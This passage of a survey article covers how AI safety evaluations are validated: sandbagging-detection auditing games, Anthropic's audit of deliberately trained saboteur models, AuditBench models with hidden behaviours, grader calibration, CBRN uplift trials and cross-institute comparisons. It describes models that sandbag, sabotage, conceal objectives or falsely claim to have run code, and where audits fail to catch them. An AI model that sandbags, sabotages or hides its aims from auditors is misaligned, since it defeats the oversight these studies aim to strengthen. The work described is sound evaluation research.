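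In the second phase, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five models correctly, catching Cedar and clearing one of the harmless models. They lowered their suspicion of the other sandbagger from 93% to 49%, which counted as a miss because the threshold was 50%. The harmless model they cleared was also at 49%, so with a threshold of 45% they would still have scored two out of five, but they would have caught the other sandbagger and misclassified the harmless model.

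Anthropic ran a similar exercise on the audit it performs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes a test with five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it, and two without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts with the settings of a real audit. A researcher who reviews results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review these, and correctly identified whether each model was a saboteur.

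| Exercise | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, first phase | 1 of 2 (1–99%) | 0 of 3 (0–71%) |
| UK institute, second phase | 1 of 2 (1–99%) | 1 of 3 (1–91%) |
| Anthropic, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 (29–100%) | 2 of 2 (16–100%) |

The ranges are exact 95% intervals and are too wide to support a precise error rate for either audit. Taylor and colleagues say the same of their own work, which covered ten models, including those in the trial game, and one team of evaluators. Even the poor first-phase score isn't clear evidence of performance below chance, because flipping a coin for each model would give one or no correct answers 19% of the time.

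The exercises were still useful because they showed where the audits went wrong. In the British game, unrelated oddities in the harmless models looked suspicious to the evaluators. A study with only sandbagging models would have hidden this weakness, and a team that flagged every model would have had a perfect score. The researchers also found that training on a single correct example of a task restored every sandbagger's full performance. This training also sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

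In Anthropic's exercise, the automated agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but the averages hid those flags, and the researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This result depended partly on the harmless models used for comparison, both of which misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent's scores alone would have been enough if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5.

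*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an earlier Anthropic paper from March 2025, varied the evaluators instead of the models. Four teams investigated one model without knowing that its makers had given it a hidden objective, and three found it. The result is some evidence of how much teams differ, but only one data point on whether such audits would work on other models.

### Larger collections

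Several groups have since built collections large enough to give narrower intervals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit it, which gave four models per behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses per run about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

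The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. The best set of tools succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall and 86.6% on the easiest version. On the hardest version, no added tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that had validated its tools only on the easiest version would have been far too confident in them.

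The 56 models may provide less information than 56 independent models would, because they include four versions of each behaviour. If the results for the four versions had a correlation of 0.5, the collection would provide about as much information as 22 independent models. All 56 also come from one original model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Every model in the collection has a hidden behaviour, so the investigator's success rate doesn't measure how often it would accuse an ordinary model of having one.

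Other work also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of altered models to train an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. With it, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. When the add-on was applied to the two sandbaggers from the British game, 33.0% of responses reported something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. Those AuditBench models had other planted behaviours, so the rate for ordinary models could be different.

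Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried to detect models that behaved more cautiously than usual during a safety test. They used prompts to produce this behaviour. Their method flags a model whose pattern of answers is improbable given its overall score, for instance because it fails easy items and passes hard ones. To control false alarms, they set the cut-off so that the method flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. If those models were independent, the false-alarm rate for similar new ones would probably be between 6% and 15%, but many of them come from the same few families.

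At that cut-off, the method detected 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category and 97% of runs in which it did so only after a trigger phrase. It detected only 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious throughout, because the answers looked like those of a consistently cautious model. Adding a comparison with the model's past results brought detection to between 94% and 97% for all three kinds. Averaging the original three detection rates would have hidden the low one, and with it the need for the comparison.

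### Whether artificial cases are too easy or too hard

Researchers planted the traits in nearly all of these models, and a test may find planted traits more or less easily than natural ones. If nobody knows which, a detection rate from altered models could overstate or understate how well the test finds natural traits.

There is good evidence that some planted traits are too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, while a natural trait may be more diffuse. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by building 61 small models with seven training methods, matched so that each quirk appeared about equally often. They then tried four techniques that detect a trait from a model's internal activity. The techniques' success still varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the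 researchers mixed them into the developer's original training data, which is closer to how a natural trait might arise. They were generally harder still to find in 96 further models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 altered models from an existing collection with a gentler method. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved, the better one common technique for reading its internals tended to work. Damage from the original training had apparently made the trait harder to detect. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that a model with its own reasons to deceive would probably have to reason about when to do so, which could make it easier to catch than the models in the game.

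Rebuilding the same model can change the result too. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) used a different base model to recreate the model from Anthropic's March 2025 exercise. Two techniques had drawn out information about the original's hidden objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but both rates were close to zero on the copy.

No one can therefore apply a standard correction to detection rates from altered models, but a team can vary how it makes those models. The AuditBench paper recommends this because nobody knows which kind of altered model best resembles future systems. If a test detects the trait in nearly every model, regardless of how the trait was added, the method of construction probably matters little. If the rates range from 22% to 51%, the team should report each one and be wary of relying on the average, which depends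 on how many models of each kind the team included.

The cases can also be arranged by difficulty. The British researchers began with two simple sandbaggers. Reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked on these, although one went undetected. The same methods failed on the harder set. Anthropic's exercise covers the easy end, with models that sabotage openly. As next steps, Treutlein and colleagues propose subtler saboteurs, some trained to hide their aims and others that notice tests. Results on such a series show roughly where a test stops working, which is more useful for a release decision than a single percentage.

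Some researchers argue that failure on an artificial case is more informative than success. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by randomly chosen rules, so the right answer was known exactly. When the models didn't explain their decisions honestly, the best techniques for reading their internals improved predictions of their behaviour by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and several gave no reliable help. Zhong and colleagues conclude that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real systems.

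If natural cases are no easier to detect than artificially altered models, poor results on altered models limit how well a test can do on natural cases, but good results don't show that it does well on them. Suppose a test catches two of ten altered models. With 95% confidence, its sensitivity to altered models is below 51%, and so is its sensitivity to natural cases. If it catches all ten, its sensitivity to altered models is above 74% with the same confidence, but that sets no minimum for its sensitivity to natural cases, which may be harder to detect.

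That assumption can fail. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models from Pando itself, and one of the techniques that had given no reliable help worked better on the less damaged versions. A team should therefore check its altered models for damage before it blames the test. The British result is limited in a different way, because the other team was trying to defeat the evaluators. The evaluators' failure is strong evidence about a developer who deliberately deceives an evaluator, but weaker evidence about accidental sandbagging.

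The most direct way to answer the objection is to try the same test on both kinds of case, as Kane and colleagues did. Their method gives a model a small amount of training towards a behaviour, because a model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. The method separated five altered models from matched controls after ten standard attempts to draw out the traits had failed, and it worked on the seven AuditBench models that had passed their screening. When they tested natural traits, the method distinguished Gemma 3 from the two models without its apparent distress. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable parameters in use, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for that behaviour, and 0% for two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in it.

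Two natural traits are too few to estimate a test's sensitivity, and other researchers had already found both. But a team can collect more natural cases over time. Whenever a harmful trait is discovered in a released model, the team can rerun its original test on that model and record whether the test would have caught the trait.

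## Checking scores against expert labels and real outcomes

Running a test on models whose capabilities are already known shows whether the whole test works, but few suitable models are available. A calibration study compares the output a test already produces with a better source of answers. In the simplest version, experts relabel some of the responses that the usual grader scored. A more ambitious version compares benchmark scores with the outcome they are meant to represent, such as what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

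### How to run a calibration study

1. Write down what counts as a positive case and which score counts as a flag.
2. Draw a random sample of responses from every model and every kind of task in the test. If some groups get extra labels, record each response's chance of selection so that the analysis can weight it correctly.
3. Have at least two experts label each response without seeing the grader's score, the other expert's label or the model's name.
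4. Resolve disagreements by a rule fixed in advance, and record how often they occur.
5. Count the grader's errors on positive and negative cases, then correct the test's score, for instance with the Rogan-Gladen formula.
6. Repeat the check whenever the grader or the tested model changes.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how steps 3 and 4 can work. The Amazon-led study tested whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or organised crime rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. If scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on an estimated probability, another expert rated the plan too. The study averaged all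 the ratings, so the extra rating reduced the effect of an outlying score but did not replace it.

The work in step 6 depends on what has changed. Each label applies to a specific response, so if only the grader changes, the team can run the new grader on the old responses and compare its scores with the existing labels. This takes little effort, but the new grader will seem more accurate than it is if its developers tuned it on those labels. If the tested model changes, the team needs labels on the new model's responses, because the grader may make new kinds of mistakes on them.

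### Why a high correlation does not give an error rate

To check the AI grader in Anthropic's Bloom tool, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 AI models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A rank correlation is 1 when two graders put the items in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated.

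Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10, so a user needs to know how often the grader puts a conversation on the wrong side of that cutoff. A rank correlation doesn't show this. Suppose humans score 40 conversations, five at each whole number from 3 to 10, and a grader scores every conversation two points lower. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But the humans score 20 conversations at 7 or above, and the grader scores only 10 of those that high, so its sensitivity is 50%.

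A grader can also have a modest correlation but make no errors that matter. If it put the right 20 of 40 transcripts above the threshold but ranked the transcripts within each half at random, its rank correlation would average 0.75, the same as Sonnet 4.5's.

Gupta and colleagues also compared scores in three bands: low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed most consistently in the low and high bands. In the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high score, the researchers found no systematic error. Some of those transcripts were full of jargon, and others contained borderline behaviour.

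A table of these bands gives the grader's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold, but 40 transcripts are too few to estimate either precisely. If 20 transcripts were truly high and the grader caught 18, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 68% to 99%. There were also only three or four transcripts per behaviour, which isn't enough to show whether the grader handles a particular behaviour badly.

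The calibration study should use the grader exactly as the real test does. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same transcripts five times, Claude models' scores rarely changed, while GPT-5's varied much more. A team that averages five GPT-5 scores during calibration but uses a single score in the real test would underestimate the grading errors in that test.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

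Landesberg and Narayan tested a complete calibration method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary instructions
- a second copy of the same system
- the same model with an unusual prompt about choosing between parallel universes
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, scored each response from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted scores.

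The method learns what trusted score to expect for each cheap score. It fits a curve, f, to the labelled responses, with the rule that a higher cheap score can never predict a lower trusted one. One version also takes the length of the response into account, because AI graders often favour long answers. If S is the cheap score and Y the trusted one, the estimate is

Average of f(S) over all responses + average of Y − f(S) over the labelled responses

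The second term corrects any remaining error in the curve. For each labelled response, it uses a curve fitted without that response, since a curve fits its own data too well. To get an interval, the method resamples the data 2,000 times and refits the curve each time.

| How the analysis treats the cheap scores | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Uses them uncorrected | 0% |
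| Calibrates them, then treats the curve as exact | 15–52% |
| Calibrates them and adds an estimate of the curve's uncertainty | 70–89% |
| Uses the full method | 93–99% |

The uncorrected intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. The second row shows that after a team calibrates its grader, most of its intervals could still be wrong if it ignores the uncertainty in the calibration. These figures exclude the misleading system, for which the calibration failed.

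Calibration mattered much less for ranking systems. The uncorrected scores ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly, and the calibrated scores 94.4%. A developer choosing between products might be able to use uncorrected scores, but a safety team comparing a rate with a release threshold would need calibrated ones.

The trusted scores came from another AI model, GPT-5, so coverage of about 95% means that the intervals usually contained GPT-5's average score, not necessarily the average a human expert would have given. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same company and received the same scoring instructions, so the experiment could not detect errors they share. Landesberg and Narayan treat the choice of trusted source as a separate question and expect real users to rely on human raters or measured results.

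The second experiment used unit tests as a more objective standard. AI systems wrote solutions to 257 programming problems, GPT-4o mini estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the tests determined whether it was. Calibrating with 97 labels reduced the typical error by 32%, and using all 974 reduced it by 84%. Unit tests can pass faulty code, as SWE-bench Verified showed, but their mistakes are less likely to match an AI grader's.

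Landesberg and Narayan also compared their curve with the Rogan-Gladen formula on 9,999 pairs of answers. With the same number of labels, the intervals were ±1.5 points for the curve and ±13.5 points for the formula. The formula reduces each score to yes or no, which loses information.

However, the formula was more robust than the curve when the calibration set and the test had different shares of positive cases. With 30% or 70% positive cases in the calibration set and about 51% in the test, the curve's estimates were off by 14 points and the formula's by less than one. Teams that test for dangerous behaviour often add positive cases to a calibration set because natural ones are rare. Teams that do this should use the formula, or weight the cases back to their natural frequency before fitting a curve.

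### The transport check

A curve fitted to one system's responses may not fit another's. To check, the team labels 50 to 200 responses from each new system, as Landesberg and Narayan suggest, and subtracts the predicted score from the trusted score for each one. If the average difference is clearly not zero, the calibration doesn't hold for that system. The team should then recalibrate with the system's own responses or not report a level for it.

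In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the curve came from the ordinary Llama system. Three of the other four systems passed the check. The fourth, the misleading one, failed because its trusted scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked last, but its predicted score made it look much better than it was.

In the programming experiment, the check also showed that GPT-4o mini, after calibration on GPT-4o's solutions, overestimated the pass rate of its own solutions by 6.5 percentage points. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to self-preference and warn against letting a model grade itself without this check. They may be right, but 81% of GPT-4o mini's solutions passed, compared with 87% of GPT-4o's, so the grader might have overestimated the pass rate of any weaker system.

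A pass is less conclusive than a failure. Suppose the differences between trusted and predicted scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 labels, the 95% interval for the average difference extends 0.055 either way, so a system with a bias of 0.05 would often pass. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, discuss the same problem in trials with human participants and recommend equivalence testing. To apply it here, the team would choose the largest bias it could accept and pass a system only if the data ruled out a larger one. With a limit of 0.05, an unbiased system would need about 140 labels to have an 80% chance of passing.

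A grader's errors can cancel out, leaving an average difference of zero. For example, it might be too harsh on short refusals and too generous to long ones. Repeating the check within ranges of the predicted score, or for each kind of task, can reveal some of these errors if there are enough labels.

### Why the study bought fewer labels than the best share

In one set-up, Landesberg and Narayan had 1,000 graded responses and labelled 50 of them, or 5%. Uncertainty in the calibration made up about 90% of the variance. Given the relative costs and variances, the square-root rule gives about 17% as the best share to label.

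The paper acknowledges that a 5% labeling rate is too low for the best precision, but uses it to save money. On average, the method still ranked about 94% of pairs correctly. For 5,000 prompts and five systems, it cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything.

The loss of precision was also modest. For the same money, they could have bought about 490 graded responses and 83 labels instead of 1,000 and 50, which would have reduced the standard error by about 14%. But one set of labels served all five systems, and their extension of the rule to shared labels raises the best share of responses to label to about 38%. A team that needs an accurate score for each system has less reason to label only 5% of responses.

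### Comparing benchmarks with human trials

Even a benchmark that scores every response correctly can be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. For biological weapons, the main concern is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the internet alone. Several studies in 2026 measured uplift in people, and their results can be compared with the models' benchmark scores.

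Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology benchmarks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions, alternating between using AI models and using the internet alone. Another 47 people with programming experience did longer tasks, each with or without AI. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

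Novices with AI scored lower than the models alone on one test and higher than the best model alone on another, so no single conversion factor would turn models' scores into scores for people using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, the best model alone scored 21.1% and novices with AI scored 27.8%, although a few participants had found questions from the exam online.

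Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that represent steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose the models based on their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang and colleagues also used.

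| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, answered by novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Typical laboratory task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Hong and colleagues. The ratios are only roughly comparable, since a success rate of 55% can't rise fivefold. Still, AI helped novices a lot with virology questions and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. Laboratory participants with AI did tend to get further than those without, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps.

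The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so its lack of a significant result doesn't show that AI gave no help. Whether the trial is informative enough depends on the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The intervals in the table exclude an effect that large, but not a doubling.

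The Amazon study covered four kinds of weapon and had 527 usable sets of plans from non-experts. Some participants planned with the model, some planned without it, and some planned without it and then revised their plans with its help. Experts rated the plans. They also judged whether the model's instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. This second judgment is close to what a knowledge benchmark measures.

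| Domain | Instructions rated expert-level or better | Material uplift found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The study set its threshold for expert-level instruction at 10%, so a team that relied on this measure would have flagged all four domains. A higher threshold wouldn't have separated domains with material uplift from those without it, because the highest rating was in a domain with no material uplift. In response to the human trial, Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse and retested the model before wider release.

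Four domains are too few to estimate an error rate, and some of the negative results could be misses. An improvement counted as material only if it was at least 10% of a rating scale, appeared in both new and revised plans, and remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks.

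Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark and laboratory results differ. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also requires hands-on skill. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

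Poor use and lack of hands-on skill were only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which means the benchmarks had overstated how useful the 2025 models were on these tasks. Newer models were giving more accurate advice by 2026, so the trial's estimate of 1.42 may be too low for current models.

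Repeating such a trial for every model would be slow. Participants in this one spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is performance with AI divided by performance without it, each BM is a benchmark score, and the βs are weights learned from the trials. Developers would then run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

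There isn't yet enough data to do this well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations, which used different tasks, and four of them report no uplift figure. A new leading model will also often score higher than any model in the earlier trials, so the regression would have to extrapolate. Landesberg and Narayan's method guards against extrapolation. It does not report a level if more than 5% of scores fall outside the range with trusted labels and the curve is flat at its ends. A similar rule for uplift would require a new trial when a model scores far above those already studied.

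### When the experts are unreliable

Calibration assumes that the trusted labels are right. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In the internet group, 5 of 76 did (95% interval about 2% to 15%), which is consistent with the prediction. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (95% interval about 1% to 13%), so the predictions greatly overestimated how much the AI would help.

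Experts who rate attack plans face a similar problem. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are projections, because nobody can ethically carry out the plans. Careful blinding and adjudication can't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

Even modest errors in the labels can badly distort a calibration. Suppose 10% of responses are truly dangerous and a grader classifies every response correctly. The expert used as the standard is right 90% of the time on both dangerous and harmless responses, so the expert labels 18% of responses dangerous, and only half of those really are. Against these labels, the perfect grader appears to have a sensitivity of 50%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction then changes the grader's estimate of the share of dangerous responses from the correct 10% to the expert's 18%. A grader that made exactly the same mistakes as the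 expert would appear perfect.

This problem grows as models become more capable than the people who check them. Zhang and colleagues write that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate the models' performance. On the three specialist biology tests for which they give figures, experts with internet access scored between 22% and 33%. These scores are a reason not to treat one expert's opinion as the truth, although checking an answer can be easier than producing one.

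Where possible, the team should measure results directly instead of relying on opinion. Hong and colleagues counted living cells with instruments and used DNA sequencing to check what participants had made, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. For software tasks, the team can run the code. For questions that need judgement, specialists can spend days establishing the answers to a small set of problems, which is more reliable than judging hundreds of new responses in a few minutes each.

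Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues suggest that AI systems could make a first set of ratings for experts to check. This would save money, but the experts would no longer be blind to the AI's ratings, and those who are unsure might accept them. A team that does this should also have experts rate some plans without seeing the AI's ratings and compare the results.

Where experts must supply the labels, the team can mix in responses whose correct labels it already knows and measure the experts' accuracy on them. In the example above, the experts labelled 18% of responses dangerous. If they are right 95% of the time on dangerous and safe responses alike, the true rate is about 14%. If they are right 85% of the time, it is about 4%. A team with a release threshold of 10% would need to know which figure is closer to the truth before relying on the labels.

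## Comparing evaluators on the same material

A team with no suitable altered models and no trusted labels can still ask another evaluator to examine the same material. Measurement laboratories do this routinely, and government AI institutes have been trying it since 2024. Comparing results is good at exposing mistakes unique to one evaluator, but it can't expose mistakes they all make.

### How laboratories do it

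According to VSL's *Proficiency Testing*, a page from an accredited Dutch provider, internal audits alone can't detect systematic errors that develop over time. Laboratories therefore take part in interlaboratory comparisons, which SAC (2026), Singapore's accreditation council, defines as exercises in which two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under conditions set in advance. Proficiency testing is a comparison that also scores each laboratory. A round has three steps:

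1. An organiser sends identical samples to all participants.
2. Each participant tests its sample with its normal methods, without knowing the expected value. LGC's *2026 Catalogue* (2026) describes this step for the schemes that company runs.
3. The organiser compares each result with an assigned value, which is the best available estimate of the right answer.

The usual score is

z = (result − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation

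Micro Precision, a calibration company, gives the customary limits for z. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a z between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a z of 3 or more in either direction calls for action.

Suppose four evaluators measure the percentage of hacking tasks that a model completes. The assigned value is 33 and the allowed standard deviation is 6.

| Evaluator | Result | z | Verdict |
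|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | −0.3 | Satisfactory |
| B | 34 | 0.2 | Satisfactory |
| C | 33 | 0 | Satisfactory |
| D | 52 | 3.2 | Investigate |

The organiser may know the right answer from how it prepared the sample. If it doesn't, it can use the participants' results instead, but this works badly in a small group. The four results above have a mean of 37.5 and a standard deviation of 9.7, which would give D a z of only 1.5. Nobody in a group of four can score higher than that with this method, because an extreme result also inflates the standard deviation. A z above 2 requires at least six participants, and a z above 3 requires at least eleven. Using the median (33.5) and an allowed deviation fixed in advance avoids the problem and gives D a z of 3.1.

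A high z is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that D made a mistake. In an AI capability test, D may have found better prompts. Poor elicitation lowers a score, whereas a model rarely completes a task it can't do unless it cheats or the grader is wrong, so an organiser who dismissed D as an outlier could be discarding the only accurate result.

### Variation within and between evaluators

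D might also have had an unusual run. To find out, each evaluator should repeat the test. Let w be the standard deviation of one evaluator's repeated results, and b the standard deviation between different evaluators' long-run averages. If k evaluators each run the test n times, the variance of the overall average is

b²/k + w²/(kn)

If the standard deviation between evaluators (b) is 5 points and the standard deviation between runs by the same evaluator (w) is 2, a single run by one evaluator has a standard error of 5.4 points. Ten runs by the same evaluator reduce it only to 5.0, while one run by each of ten evaluators reduces it to 1.7. The organiser can estimate b² by subtracting w²/n from the variance of the evaluators' averages, where n is the number of runs per evaluator.

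The formula doesn't include errors that all the evaluators share, because they affect neither w nor b.

### Declared and blind rounds

In most rounds, participants don't know the right answer but know they are taking part in an exercise, so they may give the sample to their best analyst or check it twice. In a blind round, the organiser disguises the sample as ordinary work.

For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised samples to 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics. Some laboratories missed every sample that contained cocaine, while others missed none. The laboratories did better on samples they knew to be tests, and the paper concluded that they took more care with those than with routine work.

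Blind rounds are practical too. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping mock cases into its normal casework. According to an early account of the programme, analysts had recognised only 51 of 901 completed mock cases as tests. Mock cases also check how a laboratory receives evidence and reports its findings, steps that a declared sample may bypass.

In all the AI exercises described so far, including the British sandbagging game and Anthropic's sabotage exercise, the evaluators knew that somebody was checking their work. To run a blind round, a client could commission a normal evaluation of a model whose capabilities it had already established, and reveal this only after receiving the report. The evaluator could agree in its contract to be tested this way without notice.

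### What agreement can prove

Suppose two evaluators each classify the same models as dangerous or harmless. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so

average error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2

If two evaluators disagree on 20% of models, their error rates must average at least 10%, so a comparison can show that a test is unreliable. It can't show that the test is accurate, because a low disagreement rate doesn't rule out high error rates. For example, two evaluators who both miss the same 30% of dangerous models never disagree about them.

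### The government institutes' joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the network's first joint exercise. The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links public bodies in nine countries and the European Union. In October and November 2024, its American, British and Singaporean members each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

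| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The first GSM8K results differed by more than 5 points, although all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States even used the same examples. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in the model's output length limit and in how their programs extracted the final answer. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points. If all three had started with Singapore's code, they would probably have agreed on a score that was too low.

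The SQuAD2.0 gap came from prompting. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The standard deviation between the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainty that the British and American institutes reported for their own results. Each institute could have repeated its own test many times without discovering the gap. The highest score was an outlier that deserved attention, because it came from the institute that had tried hardest to draw out the model's ability.

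Later exercises involved more countries but less independent testing. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. In related work on hacking tasks and a French dataset, the United Kingdom ran both tests and other members helped to analyse the results, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. When one institute produces all the transcripts, the others can find errors in the analysis but can't show how much their own set-ups would have changed the results.

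Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on a third exercise, which covered AI agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Humans at the participating institutes and two AI graders labelled the transcripts. The humans disagreed with one grader on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. The graders were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but a grader sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

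The human labels varied too. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Some gave a verdict even on unclear cases, while others marked them as not assessable. One model handled about 33% of tasks safely in its worst language and 57% in its best, but different institutes labelled different languages, so part of that gap may reflect differences in how strict the annotators were. Partly because of such inconsistencies, the Singaporean and Korean institutes jointly ran a further test of data leaks (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026).

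In the cybersecurity part, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models on two benchmarks, using 40 professional-level hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 tasks from Intercode. They all started with the same tools, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (units of text). Each institute then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing one tool did not significantly affect the success rate, and doubling the token limit barely raised it. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may respond differently, particularly to the token limit.

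The transcripts also revealed faults in the test itself. One Intercode task failed in all ten attempts by both models because the agent needed a file from the internet that opened in a web browser but not in the test environment. Another task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's, although a better model might have worked around many of them. Evaluators who all used this environment would have recorded the same failures, so comparing their scores would not have exposed the faults.

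### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

Comparisons are also useful within one organisation, because its reviewers change over time. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using nine groups of criteria such as delays and sound quality. Reviewer A worked on every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on.

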